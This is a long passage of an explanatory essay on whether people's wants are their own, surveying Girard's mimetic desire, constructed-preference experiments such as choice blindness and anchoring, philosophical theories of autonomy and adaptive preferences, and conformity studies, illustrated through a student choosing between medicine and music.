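The weak claim is that people copy much of what they want. Landy accepts that they copy some of it, but complains that everyone already knew this. La Rochefoucauld, for example, remarked in the seventeenth century that some people would never have fallen in love if they had never heard of it. Landy thinks finding out how often people copy would be more useful, and that sweeping statements like Girard's make this harder.

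The weak claim can still trouble Ana, depending on how often people notice that they are copying. Plenty of children, for example, say that they want to be doctors like their mothers. Suppose, with invented figures, that a person has a hundred wants, has copied fifty of them, and recognizes twenty-five of the copies. The other seventy-five wants all feel like her own, though a third of them are copies. Her feeling is then some evidence, because it lowers the chance that a given want is a copy from a half to a third. If she had copied ninety-five and noticed none, all hundred would feel like her own, so the feeling would be no evidence. Girard gives no figures for how much people copy or how often they notice, and neither can be worked out from a rise of two points in a hundred for a jar on a table.

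## The view that preferences are formed when they are asked for

Girard and Landy disagree about where Ana's want came from, but both assume that she has one. Some psychologists doubt that she does. They think that if someone asks Ana whether she would rather study medicine or music, she may put together a *constructed preference* from whatever comes to mind instead of retrieving one from memory. It only makes sense to ask whose preference it is after she has formed it, and by then the person who asked her may have helped to form it.

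Lichtenstein and Slovic, in the research collection *The Construction of Preference* (2006), ask whether people know what they want or must sometimes construct their preferences on the spot, "using whatever cues are available". The two psychologists had been running experiments on this since the 1960s. Slovic (1995), in an article also called *The Construction of Preference*, retells a story about three baseball umpires, whose job is to rule on each pitch. One says he calls them as he sees them, and another says he calls them as they are. The third says, "They ain't nothing till I call them." Slovic thinks the evidence about preferences fits the third umpire's view best.

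He limits this claim to options that are important, complex and perhaps unfamiliar, and his examples include jobs, careers, gambles, homes and surgical treatments. The cognitive scientist Nick Chater has since taken the idea much further, arguing that people have no hidden store of preferences and improvise them from moment to moment.

### Choosing one bet and pricing the other higher

If people have a settled preference between two gambles, a researcher should be able to discover it either by asking them to choose or by asking what each gamble is worth to them. Lichtenstein and Slovic tested this on the floor of the Four Queens Casino in Las Vegas. In one pair of bets, each chip was worth 25 cents:

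| | Win | Lose |
|---|---|---|
| P bet | 11 chances in 12 of winning 12 chips | 1 chance in 12 of losing 24 chips |
| $ bet | 2 chances in 12 of winning 79 chips | 10 chances in 12 of losing 5 chips |

Both bets would earn an average of 9 chips per play: (11 × 12 − 1 × 24) / 12 for the P bet and (2 × 79 − 10 × 5) / 12 for the $ bet. They differ only in the chances and sizes of their wins and losses.

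Participants first chose between the P bet and the $ bet, and later named the lowest price at which they would sell each one. They chose the two bets about equally often, but asked a higher price for the $ bet about 88% of the time. Even among people who had chosen the P bet, 87% put a higher price on the $ bet.

Someone who answers like this can lose money without playing either bet. Suppose a woman prefers the P bet but values it at 9 chips and the $ bet at 14 (these prices are invented). An experimenter sells her the $ bet for 14 chips, lets her swap it for the P bet, and buys the P bet back for 9. She has lost 5 chips and holds no bet, and the experimenter can repeat the trades. Some participants still kept to their answers.

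These reversals probably happen because the two questions draw attention to different things. When people name a price, they seem to start from the amount they could win and lower it for the odds, but not by enough. When they choose, they give more weight to their chances of winning. Slovic and two colleagues tested this by replacing some of the money prizes with prizes that are harder to price, such as a dinner for two or a week's cinema pass. The share of reversals fell from 41% to 24%.

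The economists David Grether and Charles Plott set out to discredit these results. They listed thirteen possible flaws, including that people might behave oddly because the experimenters were psychologists. They added financial incentives and had economists run the sessions, but the reversals persisted. Other researchers eventually eliminated the reversals in experimental markets with repeated rounds, feedback and harsh penalties for inconsistency. Participants may have discovered which bet they had preferred all along, or they may just have learned to make their answers agree because inconsistency was penalized.

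Irwin, Slovic and two colleagues found the same pattern beyond bets with the same average payoff, which arguably give people little reason to prefer either one. They asked people to compare cleaner air with a better computer. People tended to choose the cleaner air but put a higher price on the computer, and 41% reversed their preference in this way. They probably cared about both but had never worked out how much of one they would give up for the other.

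### Arbitrary prices in a sensible order

An irrelevant number can change how much people are willing to pay for a product. In *Coherent Arbitrariness*, Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec (2003) showed 55 business students six products, including wine, chocolates and computer accessories. Each student first said whether they would buy each product at a price in dollars equal to the last two digits of their social security number, and then gave the most they would pay. They knew that either answer might commit them to buying a product. Students whose digits were in the top fifth would pay $56 on average for a cordless keyboard, compared with $16 for students in the bottom fifth.

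The students nevertheless agreed on which products were worth more. More than 95% of them valued the keyboard above a cordless trackball, and the highly rated wine above the lower-rated one. Ariely and colleagues explain both results by supposing that people start with a range of acceptable prices. A student might be willing to pay between $5 and $30 for an ordinary bottle of wine. If someone asks whether she would pay $25, she might say yes or no, but once she says yes, she has to value a better bottle at more than $25. Her later answers then seem to come from settled values, though her first answer was close to arbitrary.

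Ariely and colleagues also tested an experience that people had just had, to rule out the explanation that the students just didn't know enough about the products. They played an unpleasant high-pitched sound to 132 people for thirty seconds, then asked some of them whether they would listen again for 10 cents and others whether they would for 50 cents. Everyone then stated the lowest payment they would accept for hearing the sound for various lengths of time. People who had been asked about 50 cents wanted nearly 60 cents on average, and those who had been asked about 10 cents wanted about 40. The difference did not wear off as they heard more of the sound.

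The general effect is well established, but this use of it is less well supported. According to *Fifty Years of Anchoring Effects*, a meta-analysis of 2,601 results, irrelevant numbers have a large effect on people's judgments overall. The effect shrinks, or may vanish, when the number is random or when people have a financial incentive, and the keyboard experiment had both features. Some of the students may have taken the price in the question as a hint about what the product was worth. When people roll dice to produce the number themselves and so can't mistake it for a hint, researchers have found almost no effect on the prices they give.

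This weakens the claim that an arbitrary number can create a preference, but it doesn't show that the students had firm prices in mind, because someone who knew exactly what a keyboard was worth to her wouldn't have needed a hint.

### Defending a choice one did not make

People may have no price in mind for something and still know which of two things they like better. Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005), in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, tested this with photos of women's faces. They showed 120 people fifteen pairs of photos and asked them to point to the more attractive face in each pair. For three of the pairs, the experimenter used a card trick to hand participants the photo they had rejected, then asked why they had chosen it.

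Participants noticed only 13% of the 354 swaps at the time. Including people who said later that they had noticed something, Johansson and colleagues put the total at no more than 26%. Participants noticed slightly more swaps when they had more time to choose, but the similarity of the two faces made no difference. The researchers called this failure to notice *choice blindness*.

Most people readily explained the choice they hadn't made. Independent raters found these explanations as confident, detailed and emotional as the ones people gave for their real choices. Some mentioned features that only the rejected face had, such as dark hair when they had chosen a blonde woman. A few instead praised the smile of a woman who looked solemn in the picture they were holding, so they must have been remembering their original choice.

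Johansson and colleagues raise the possibility that people invent most of their reasons, including the ones they give for choices they really made. The experiment doesn't establish this, because people can sound equally confident when they are right and when they are wrong. But the experiment does mean that Ana's fluent explanation of why she chose medicine is weak evidence that the reasons she gives are the real ones.

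The effect extends beyond photographs to tastes and smells. Hall, Johansson and colleagues (2010), in *Magic at the marketplace*, set up a stall in a supermarket where shoppers tasted two jams or smelled two teas and said which they preferred. The researchers then secretly switched the containers' contents and asked the shoppers to try their favorite again. Shoppers detected no more than a third of the switches. Even with flavors as different as cinnamon-apple and bitter grapefruit, they detected no more than half.

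Someone who misses a swap may still have had a preference. She may have forgotten which face she chose, or trusted the card in her hand more than her memory, especially when nothing depended on the choice. People's later choices and ratings are better evidence that preferences are formed when they are asked for. In *Choice Blindness and Preference Change* (Johansson, Hall and colleagues, 2013), people who chose and rated the faces again tended to shift towards the ones they wrongly believed they had chosen. *The right face at the wrong place* (2023) lists among the possible causes that they were trying to stay consistent, or that they remembered a face better because they thought it was their choice.

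Choosing something can also make people like it more even when no one tricks them. When someone rates an option higher after freely choosing it, they may have liked it better from the start, and the first rating may have missed this. One experiment in *I Choose, Therefore I Like* avoids this problem by having 22 people choose blindly between faces they had rated equally. They liked the chosen faces more afterwards, even though they knew by then that the choices had been random. If the same effect occurs with careers, Ana may want medicine a little more each time she tells someone she has chosen it.

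### Preferences that wait for the product

Itamar Simonson, who studies marketing, thinks researchers have made too much of such results. To show that a small change in a question can alter an answer, they need options that people feel nearly indifferent about or know little about, so their experiments tend to test weak preferences. Simonson argues that people also have inherent preferences, which are dispositions to like certain things that people may not discover until they experience those things. For example, a shopper who has to say whether she prefers soft or firm pillows may make up an answer. After sleeping a night on each, she will probably find that one suits her better, and the wording of the shop's question will have had little effect on which one.

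Someone could even have an inherent preference for a product that nobody has invented yet. Such a disposition is not a ranking stored in memory, as Lichtenstein and Slovic could point out, but it means the shopper's answer can be right or wrong. If she says she prefers a soft pillow and then sleeps badly on one, she was mistaken about herself. On the strongest version of the constructive view, she had no preference to be mistaken about when she answered.

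The experiments with noise and jam are hard for Simonson to explain, because people had already heard or tasted what they were judging. He could answer that people who dislike a noise may still have no idea how many cents their dislike is worth. The jam results are harder to explain, since shoppers missed at least half of the switches even between very different flavors. But they may not have cared much which jam they got. *The right face at the wrong place* mentions that people notice swaps more often when their original preference was strong. In *Constructive Alignment*, Kanwal and Tran (2026) likewise conclude from earlier research that choosing changes people's preferences mostly when those preferences start out weak or uncertain.

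Chater and his co-authors accept that some preferences are stable. Johansson, Hall and Chater (2011) open *Preference change through choice* with a sketch by the comedian Eddie Izzard, in which an inquisitor offers heretics a choice between cake and death. They joke that this choice is one of the last safe havens for economic theories that assume stable preferences. Most decisions are less clear-cut, though many matter more to people than judging which of two strangers is more attractive.

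People's reports of their general willingness to take risks tend to be fairly stable over months and years, though their choices between particular gambles are much less so. If people made up all their tastes on the spot, they would often contradict themselves when asked again months later. Identical twins are also more alike than fraternal twins in their attitudes to risk and in some of their tastes, which suggests that genes play a part. People probably inherit broad tendencies, such as caution or a sweet tooth, rather than specific preferences, such as a ranking of medical schools.

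Stable answers don't prove that a person has stored them, either. Someone who can't remember which of two routes is shorter may work it out from the map every time and always get the same result. Similarly, a person could construct a preference anew each time and reach the same one because they start from the same values and facts.

### The same patients, asked again

In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) tested how steady people are on a question that matters by asking them repeatedly who should get a kidney. Each question described two hypothetical patients who needed a transplant when only one kidney was available. It gave eight facts about each, such as how many children depended on them, how many years of life they would gain and how much they used to drink. Participants answered sixty questions per session, with about two days between sessions. Six of the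 questions appeared twice in every session, with the facts in a different order each time so that people wouldn't recognize them.

The results cover the 404 people who completed three to five sessions and passed the attention checks. On average, they departed from their own most common answer 6 to 20% of the time, depending on the question. They were most consistent when seven of the eight facts favored the same patient, and less consistent when the facts were more evenly balanced. Someone who tossed a coin every time would depart from their most common answer roughly 34 to 38% of the time. So even on the hard questions, people were not simply making up an answer each time.

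Some people answered much more consistently than others. Those who relied on only a few of the facts were more consistent, and over the sessions they relied even more on whichever fact mattered most to them. The least consistent people considered more of the facts and kept changing how much weight they gave to each. People who took longer to answer were slightly less consistent.

Keswani and colleagues then trained AI models to predict each person's answers. They compared people who were steady both in their answers and in how they weighed the facts with people who were unsteady in both. When each model was trained on only one person's answers, its error rate was up to 16 percentage points higher for the unsteady group. A language model trained on everyone's answers made more errors overall, but the gap between the groups was 5 percentage points. The researchers also trained models on a single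 session and tested them on later ones. In three of the four tests, errors for the unsteady group increased with time. Some of this error is unavoidable, because no model can reliably predict an answer that changes from day to day.

The changes are harder to interpret. People who narrowed their attention to one or two facts may have been getting tired, or may have worked out what they cared about. Those who kept changing how much weight they gave each fact may not have made up their minds, or may have thought each case deserved a fresh look. A developer would want to follow a considered change of mind and ignore one caused by fatigue, but Keswani and colleagues conclude that people's choices alone aren't enough to tell which is which. They suggest asking people for their reasons. That may help, though participants in the face experiment gave reasons even for choices they had never made.

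### Found and made

Strong reactions to things people have experienced, such as hatred of a noise, seem to exist before anyone asks about them. So do rankings where one option is better in nearly every way the person cares about, which would explain why the students agreed about the wine and why the easiest kidney questions got the most stable answers.

People are more likely to form a preference when asked if they have to trade one thing they care about against another, put a number on how much they value something, or judge something they have never tried. They may know what they care about and still have no ranking until somebody asks for one. Kanwal and Tran similarly distinguish between layers of preference, with broad values such as security and achievement lasting longer than momentary wants.

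Ana's wish to study medicine probably includes both preferences she already has and preferences she has yet to form. By paying attention, she can find out whether she was absorbed during her week at the clinic, or whether she bores easily in chemistry lessons. But she has to decide whether an absorbing job is worth ten years of training and most of her evenings at the piano, and she may not have an answer yet. The way the AI assistant asks could influence her answer. If it asks her to choose between medicine and music, she may go by whichever consideration is easiest to defend. If it asks how much salary she would give up to be a musician, she may think mainly about money.

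Doctors face the same difficulty when they explain treatments to patients. According to Slovic, the philosopher Douglas MacLean argues that a doctor who sets out the options is helping to construct the patient's preference, and should do so consciously and without dominating the patient. Slovic and two colleagues similarly advised researchers who ask the public what a wetland or cleaner air is worth to work "not as archaeologists, carefully uncovering what is there, but as architects". The person being asked still has to approve the result, but someone with no experience of the options may accept the first one they are shown. Ana's mother may have influenced her preference by being the first to ask what kind of doctor she wanted to be.

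## The view that a want can be one's own whatever its origin

Ana's mother may have helped form her wish to be a doctor, and the wish may still be Ana's own. Many philosophers of autonomy think independence from other people is the wrong test. The usual reason, given in the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy, ethical*, is that society and culture influence everyone deeply, so nobody would be autonomous if autonomy required people to create their desires from nothing. Autonomy requires only that people can assess their desires critically.

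Some desires still seem alien to the people who have them. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Personal Autonomy* (2002), philosophers widely agree that brainwashing and addiction threaten autonomy, but they disagree about why. Outside causes alone can't be the reason, because a daughter's interest in her mother's work has them too. Some philosophers accept that causes beyond a person's control always undermine autonomy, but most look for the difference in how a person relates to what she wants.

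### Wanting to want

Harry Frankfurt's theory is the best known. His 1971 paper *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* (reprinted in Watson's 1982 collection *Free Will*) distinguishes *first-order desires*, which are desires to do something, such as practice the piano, from *second-order desires*, which are desires to have or not to have certain first-order desires. Second-order desires are much like the meta-preferences that Ashton and Franklin discuss. Frankfurt is mainly interested in *second-order volitions*, which people have when they want a particular desire to be the one that moves them to act. A doctor who treats addicts might want to feel a craving for the drug so that he understands his patients better, without wanting the craving to make him take it. He has a second-order desire but no second-order volition.

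Frankfurt imagines three addicts with the same irresistible craving. The first hates it and fights it in vain. The craving is literally his, but he has sided with his desire to abstain, so he can say that a force other than his own makes him take the drug. The second, whom Frankfurt calls a wanton, doesn't care which of his desires he acts on. The third is delighted to be addicted and would try to revive the craving if it faded. Frankfurt says this addict takes the drug of his own free will, even though he could not have stopped himself.

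Suppose Ana fills in her application because she dreads disappointing her father, and she wishes this dread did not move her. On Frankfurt's account, the dread is alien to her, like the unwilling addict's craving. But if her interest in medicine moves her and she is glad it does, the interest is her own, even if she got it from her mother. Frankfurt allows that the willing addict may be fully responsible for taking the drug even if someone else deliberately made him an addict.

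In an essay in the same collection, Watson asks why second-order volitions should have any special authority. A volition is only another desire, so adding one to a conflict just adds another competing desire. Ana could be glad that medicine attracts her, yet not care about being glad. If her volition needs the support of a third-order desire, that desire needs the support of a fourth-order one, and so on without end. Frankfurt had tried to answer this in his paper by saying that when a person commits herself decisively to a desire, the commitment "resounds" through all the higher orders and leaves no further question to ask. Watson replies that this either stops the series arbitrarily or relies on the commitment itself to make the desire her own, in which case the theory doesn't need higher-order desires.

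Frankfurt later appealed to satisfaction, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Personal Autonomy* describes as an absence of restlessness or resistance towards one's motives. This stops the regress, because being at ease with a desire isn't a further desire. But if Ana has never seriously considered anything except medicine, she may feel no restlessness simply because she has nothing to compare it with.

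Watson thinks people usually ask which course of action is worth pursuing, and rarely ask which of their desires they want to win. He holds that people act freely when their actions follow from their values, meaning the ends and principles they would defend in a calm and honest moment. He mentions someone whose reluctance to move away from their family comes only from their upbringing and doesn't match any judgment about what they should do. If Ana thinks music would be the better life for her, but guilt stops her from applying to a conservatory, Watson would say that her guilt also comes only from her upbringing and doesn't match her judgment.

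But her upbringing may also have shaped what she thinks is worthwhile. Watson raises this problem using *Brave New World*, Aldous Huxley's novel about a state that conditions people to like the lives it assigns them. Its citizens might well have the second-order volitions that Frankfurt requires. Watson accepts that the problem applies to his own theory too.

### Endorsements that someone else arranged

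Gerald Dworkin, whose theory was similar to Frankfurt's, added a condition to exclude such cases. People must endorse their desires, and this endorsement must not come from others deceiving them, manipulating them or otherwise subverting their ability to reflect. Dworkin called this condition procedural independence. It restricts how people come to endorse a desire but not what they desire, so he accepted that an autonomous person could be "a tyrant or a slave".

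If Ana's mother took her to the clinic, answered her questions honestly and let her see a bad night shift, she made Ana better able to judge. If her mother hid a letter inviting Ana to audition at a music school, she got Ana to endorse medicine by deceiving her. Seventeen years of hearing at dinner that medicine is a fine life are harder to classify, because they may have given Ana accurate information while making other lives hard to imagine.

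The encyclopedia's entry on personal autonomy presents this as a general difficulty. To say which influences subvert reflection, a theory has to distinguish them from influences that leave people governing themselves, but self-government is what the theory was supposed to explain. One possible answer is that these influences make people unresponsive to reasons. Ana's endorsement would then count if she would give up medicine on finding good reason to. But a manipulator could give someone endorsements that respond very well to reasons. People can also govern themselves while being unresponsive to reasons. Othello may have been too jealous to weigh the evidence that his wife was faithful, but he still governed himself when he murdered her.

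### Learning how a want arose

John Christman lets the person who has the desire decide which influences matter. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Feminist Perspectives on Autonomy* describes two versions of his test. In the earlier one, a desire is authentic if the person didn't resist its development while paying attention to it, or wouldn't have resisted if she had paid attention. In the later one, a desire is authentic if she wouldn't feel alienated from it after reflecting critically on how it arose. She would be alienated if she judged the desire to be bad or reacted to it with a negative emotion.

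Suppose Ana becomes a doctor and learns at thirty that her mother hid the letter from the music school. She might be furious and no longer want to practice medicine, or she might be just as furious and still be glad to be a doctor. In the second case, her want passes the later test but probably fails the earlier one, because she would have objected to her mother's trick if she had noticed it. The later test seems closer to how people think about their own lives, since many value things they came to in ways they regret.

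Both versions avoid a list of forbidden influences, but they depend on facts Ana may never learn and on a prediction of how she would react. Anyone who wants to detect inauthentic values from the outside, as Anthropic has tried to do with conversations between users and its AI assistant, has to find a substitute for her answer.

The philosopher Paul Benson objects that some influences shape both what people want and how they would react to learning about those influences. His example is a successful eighteen-year-old student who has many friends but feels bad about herself because she doesn't have "the right look". She spends a lot of time and money on her hair, make-up and body. She has absorbed the idea that her worth depends on her appearance so deeply that she probably wouldn't have resisted it even if she had noticed herself learning it. She therefore passes Christman's earlier test,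 though many feminists doubt that the desire is really hers.

Ana could pass for a similar reason. If her parents taught her that good parents steer their children, she may not mind finding out that they steered her. Her approval would then be weaker evidence that they were right to steer her than if she had learned her ideas about parenting from someone else, though this doesn't show that they were wrong.

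### Relationships as part of autonomy

Feminist philosophers have developed relational theories of autonomy, many of which Catriona Mackenzie and Natalie Stoljar brought together in a 2000 collection. In some of these theories, parents, teachers and friends help people develop the skills they need to govern themselves, or damage those skills. In others, certain relationships or social conditions are part of the definition of autonomy, so a person who reflects perfectly well may still not be autonomous.

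These theories are partly a response to Thomas Hill's example of the Deferential Wife. She wears the clothes her husband likes, moves to a new city for his job and makes love whenever he is in the mood. She tends not to form interests of her own, and when she does, she considers them less important than his. Because she has no doubts about any of this, Frankfurt's theory seems to imply that she is autonomous. Khader (2020) reports that feminists disagree about similar cases. Some think a woman who believes on reflection that wives should submit can live a traditional life autonomously. Others think any theory that implies this must be wrong.

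Marina Oshana argues that to be autonomous, a person must have real power over the important matters in her life. The Deferential Wife lacks autonomy, she writes, "not because she wants to be subservient, but because she is subservient". By the same reasoning, a newly released prisoner can be autonomous even if he would prefer to go back to prison. If Ana's parents would cut her off for studying anything but medicine, she has less control over her life, even if she would have chosen medicine anyway. But Oshana's theory is about a person's life as a whole, so it can show that Ana is in a bad position to choose without showing whether this particular want is hers.

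Critics worry that this theory encourages paternalism. It may also be disrespectful to tell a thoughtful woman who accepts her position that she isn't governing herself. Diana Meyers adds that some people flourish by defying oppressive norms, so oppression doesn't always destroy autonomy.

Andrea Westlund looks instead at how people respond when others challenge their commitments. She compares two fundamentalist women who both accept a subordinate position. One is prepared to consider and answer criticism, even if it doesn't persuade her, and the other is not. Westlund considers only the first woman autonomous. If a friend asks Ana why she wants to study medicine, she passes this test by taking the question seriously and answering for herself, but fails if she can only repeat what her mother thinks. Her reasons don't have to be the true causes of her want, which she may not know. People in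 the face experiment readily gave reasons for choices they had never made.

Westlund's test may be too easy to pass, because people who have thoroughly absorbed an oppressive norm can be its most confident defenders. Benson's student, for example, could probably explain at length why looks matter. *Islamist Women’s Agency and Relational Autonomy*, an essay on women in Egypt's mosque movement, makes a different objection to both Westlund and Oshana. It argues that theories built around self-government can't explain what these women are doing when they try to perfect their moral capacity.

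Benson also describes a woman who can reason well but no longer trusts her own reasoning. Her husband, a doctor, treats her excitable and passionate nature as a sign of mental instability. She respects his expertise, so she comes to believe him and feels incompetent to run her own life. Benson concludes that autonomy requires a sense of one's own worth. Ana could lose that sense too if her parents always treated her opinions about her future as childish.

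Mackenzie later proposed that these theories describe separate dimensions of autonomy. People need opportunities to act on their decisions, the skills to make them, and a sense that they are entitled to make them. This describes Ana's situation better than a single verdict on whether she is autonomous, since she might have money and good judgment and still feel that the decision belongs to her parents. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that Mackenzie's proposal leaves open whether someone can be fully autonomous in only one of these ways.

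### The fox and the grapes

In an old fable, a fox who can't reach some grapes decides that he didn't want them anyway. The philosopher Jon Elster used it to explain *adaptive preferences*, which have shrunk or shifted to fit a person's options. The fox changes his mind without learning anything new about the grapes. Elster describes a "blind psychic process" that spares him the discomfort of wanting what he can't have. If Ana failed an audition and soon afterwards began to think that musicians lead shallow lives, she might have adapted in the same way.

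Amartya Sen and Martha Nussbaum use the idea more broadly, to cover what people come to accept through lifelong habit. Nussbaum discusses Vasanti, a poor working woman in India whose husband abused her. Vasanti thought the abuse was painful and bad, but also something women simply have to put up with. Unlike the fox, who wanted the grapes until he found he couldn't reach them, people in Vasanti's position may never have expected anything better.

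Sen and Nussbaum drew on such cases to argue against measuring people's welfare by how satisfied they are. People who have very little can protect themselves from constant disappointment by hoping for little. If welfare means getting what one wants, they may seem to be doing almost as well as people who have far more. By that measure, a government could raise welfare by persuading its citizens to expect less. Sen and Nussbaum proposed looking instead at *capabilities*, which are what people are actually able to do and be, such as being well nourished, educated and safe from violence.

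This argument works even if an adapted preference is the person's own. Suppose Vasanti accepted her marriage, endorsed her acceptance, and still endorsed it after learning how it came about. Her contentment would be poor evidence that her life was going well. The same may be true of some less privileged students who don't apply to medical school. A student who dropped the idea at twelve because nobody like her became a doctor might say in a survey ten years later that she has the career she wanted.

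### When adapting is reasonable

People sometimes adapt knowing what they are giving up. Uma Narayan describes the Sufi Pirzadi, a community of Muslim women in India who live in relative seclusion at home and veil in public. They acknowledge that this severely limits their education and mobility and makes them dependent on men. They also value its benefits, including a reputation for modesty and a higher standing than other Muslim women. Narayan objects to treating such women as "compliant dupes of patriarchy".

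Marilyn Friedman makes a similar argument about a woman who stays with an abusive husband because of her religious or moral beliefs about marriage. Friedman grants that choices made under coercion are less likely to reflect what a person really cares about. But if the woman cares more about those beliefs than about her future autonomy, her choice can still be autonomous.

Serene Khader keeps the idea of adaptive preferences but separates it from autonomy. In her view, these preferences are a problem because they conflict with a person's basic flourishing and arose in bad conditions. Someone who has them may still have thought carefully and made the best of her options. So an aid organization can have good reason to offer her better options without claiming that she can't think for herself.

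Calling someone's preference adaptive can also lead others to dismiss what they say. If a woman says she accepts seclusion and an outsider replies that she has merely adapted to it, the outsider no longer treats her words as evidence of what is good for her. If she objects, the outsider can attribute that to adaptation too. The problem is worse when Western scholars make these judgments about women elsewhere. Some philosophers answer that saying a person lacks autonomy in some respect isn't disrespectful in itself. That seems right, provided the claim rests on more than the preference. For example, if women who safely gain another option usually take it, that is some evidence that others like them have adapted.

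### Choosing a pen in Mumbai

People may also go against their own preferences because they think a good person should. In *Let Your Preference Be Your Guide*, Savani, Markus and Conner (2008) compared college students in Mumbai with students in northern California across six studies. They chose middle-class groups with similar shopping experience, so that differences in wealth or familiarity with the products would be less likely to explain the results.

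Students in Mumbai and California were about equally quick to rate pictures of shirts, cups, watches and other products. They were also about equally consistent. When they rated the same items again, they gave the same rating 60% of the time in Mumbai and 63% in California. So the Indian students' preferences were roughly as stable as the Americans', but the Indian students relied on them less when they had to choose. When asked which of four items they would take, the Americans picked the one they had rated highest in 73% of trials, and the Indians did so in 63%.

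The difference was larger when students could keep what they chose. Savani and colleagues asked students to rate five pens, then let each student choose one to keep. Of the American students, 84% took the pen they had rated highest, compared with 62% of the Indian students. Anyone who treated these choices as revealed preferences would have been wrong about the favorite pen of roughly one in six Americans and more than one in three Indians.

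In another experiment, students chose a pen, but the experimenter took it away from some of them, saying it was the last of its kind, and gave them a different one. Americans who got a replacement liked it less than other Americans liked the pen they had freely chosen. Among Indian students, the two groups liked their pens equally. The results were similar when the experimenter picked the student's pen at the start.

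Savani and colleagues couldn't fully explain the difference. They found no sign that the Indian students had been too polite to take the pen they thought was most expensive. Making the choice more social, for example by having a friend watch, didn't bring the students' choices closer to their ratings. A later study, *When norms loom larger than the self* (Savani, Wadhwa and colleagues, 2015), suggests an explanation. It found that both Americans and Indians expected others to disapprove of people who choose mainly by their own preferences. According to a summary by Nanyang Technological University (2017), Indian participants' choices shifted more than Americans' when researchers changed what participants believed the norm to be. So the two groups may differ more in how closely they follow norms than in which norms they see around them.

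Most of the Mumbai students took their favorite pen, though only a fifth would have done so by picking at random, so these results don't show that Indians in general ignore their preferences. Savani and colleagues warn that their results are about everyday purchases and don't extend to careers or marriage. But they do mention a 1995 survey in which about half of the Indian respondents, compared with 5% of the Americans, said they would marry someone they didn't love who had every other quality they wanted.

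Class may matter as well as country. Savani and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which working-class white Americans, unlike middle-class ones, didn't like a pen more when they had chosen it themselves. *Social Class Differences in Consumer Choices* (2016) also reports that working-class people are more sensitive to other people's choices than middle-class people are.

In *Preferences Don't Have to Be Personal* (2014), Riemer, Shavitt and colleagues argue from studies like these that psychologists have mistaken a Western ideal for a general theory of how people form attitudes. They contrast two mothers shopping for their daughters' clothes. The American mother keeps asking her daughter what she prefers, while the Chinese mother asks the shop assistant what most people are buying. In many cultures, they argue, people routinely build others' views into their own attitudes and find this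 reassuring, rather than a struggle between an authentic self and outside pressure. The article proposes a theory and reviews earlier studies, including some by its authors, but it doesn't test how often people experience conformity this way.

If Riemer and colleagues are right, it would be a mistake to look for Ana's real preference by subtracting her family's influence from what she says. She may want to do what her family hopes for, and consider their hopes a good reason to choose medicine. Frankfurt and Christman could accept this want as her own if she endorses it and would still endorse it after learning how it arose. But a young woman who feels free to weigh her family's hopes differs from one who thinks she isn't entitled to disagree, and a culture that values family duty can contain both.

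## How far others change our wants, and whether we notice

Under Christman's later test, a want is Ana's own if she would still accept it after learning how it arose. She can apply this test only if she can find out how the want arose, and Girard thought people usually can't. Psychologists have studied parts of Girard's claim for decades by influencing people and then asking them what influenced them.

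To find out how far others change our wants, we first have to separate changes in what people want from changes in what they say they want. If Ana tells her grandfather that she can't wait to start medical school, he may have made her want to go, or she may just be trying to please him. Psychologists call it *private acceptance* when people come to share the views of those around them, and *public compliance* when they only go along with them. Ana's wants change only if she privately accepts her grandfather's view.

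### Wrong answers in company

The best-known experiments on conformity measure what people will say in front of others. *Opinions and Social Pressure* (Asch, 1955) describes a test of 123 college students. Each student joined a group of young men who were secretly working with Asch, and everyone had to say aloud which of three lines was as long as a fourth. On twelve of the eighteen rounds, the others all gave the same wrong answer. When the others did this, the students gave the wrong answer 36.8% of the time, whereas people make mistakes on this task less than 1% of the time without group pressure.

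Asch then varied the size of the group and whether it was unanimous. A single opponent had almost no effect. With three opponents, students gave wrong answers 31.8% of the time, and larger groups raised that rate little. When one other person gave the right answers, students made only a quarter as many mistakes. They felt warmly towards this partner, but denied that he was the reason they had stood firm.

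About a quarter of the students in Asch's experiments never went along with the group. *Manufacturing Pessimism* criticizes psychologists for usually presenting the experiments as a plain demonstration of conformity, although most of the answers were independent.

The students who gave in did so for different reasons. Some quickly decided that they were wrong and the group was right. Others didn't want to "spoil" the results, or thought the disagreement revealed some defect in themselves that they had to hide. So the same wrong answer could come from a changed belief or from fear of embarrassment, but not from a changed want, since the students had no reason to prefer one line to another. The experiment mainly gives Ana's friends a reason to be careful in interpreting what she says at a table with three doctors.

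This kind of conformity has also been found outside the American students of the 1950s. In *The power of social influence*, Franzen and Mader (2023) repeated the experiment with 210 people at a Swiss university, who gave wrong answers 33% of the time. When the researchers paid people for correct answers, the figure fell to 25%. They also asked political questions, such as whether trade unions should have more power, and found a conformity rate of 38%. Political opinions are closer to wants than judgments about lines are. But people again answered in front of the group, so we can't tell how many had changed their minds.

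### Private ratings of faces

Asking people in private may not reveal what they really think. *Social Influence Modulates the Neural Computation of Value* (Zaki, Schirmer and Mitchell, 2011) cites an analysis of nearly a hundred studies in which people agreed with others just as much when they answered anonymously. This was true even of tasks like Asch's, where few people can have believed the wrong answers they gave. People may conform out of habit, or because they imagine an audience.

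Zaki and colleagues therefore looked for changes in the brain. They asked fourteen men to rate photographs of 180 women's faces from 1 to 7. After most of his ratings, each man saw a made-up average that he believed came from several hundred other young men. This average was two or three points higher than his own rating for about 30 faces and two or three points lower for about 30 others. For the rest, it either matched his rating or wasn't shown. Half an hour later, the men rated all the faces again in a brain scanner, without seeing any averages.

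Ratings can drift even without social influence. Someone who gives a face an unusually low score will probably rate it higher the next time, and a low first score also leaves more room for the group's average to be higher. Zaki and colleagues therefore compared faces that the men had at first found equally attractive, so that they wouldn't mistake this drift for influence. On average, ratings rose by 0.10 points for faces that other men had supposedly liked more and fell by 0.33 points for faces they had supposedly liked less.

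In the scans, the nucleus accumbens and the orbitofrontal cortex, brain areas that respond more strongly to things people value, also responded more to the faces that other men had supposedly preferred. The same areas responded when the men won small sums of money in a separate task. Zaki and colleagues infer that the men had really come to value those faces more. Someone who only wants to fit in can change his rating, but he has no obvious way to change this brain response.

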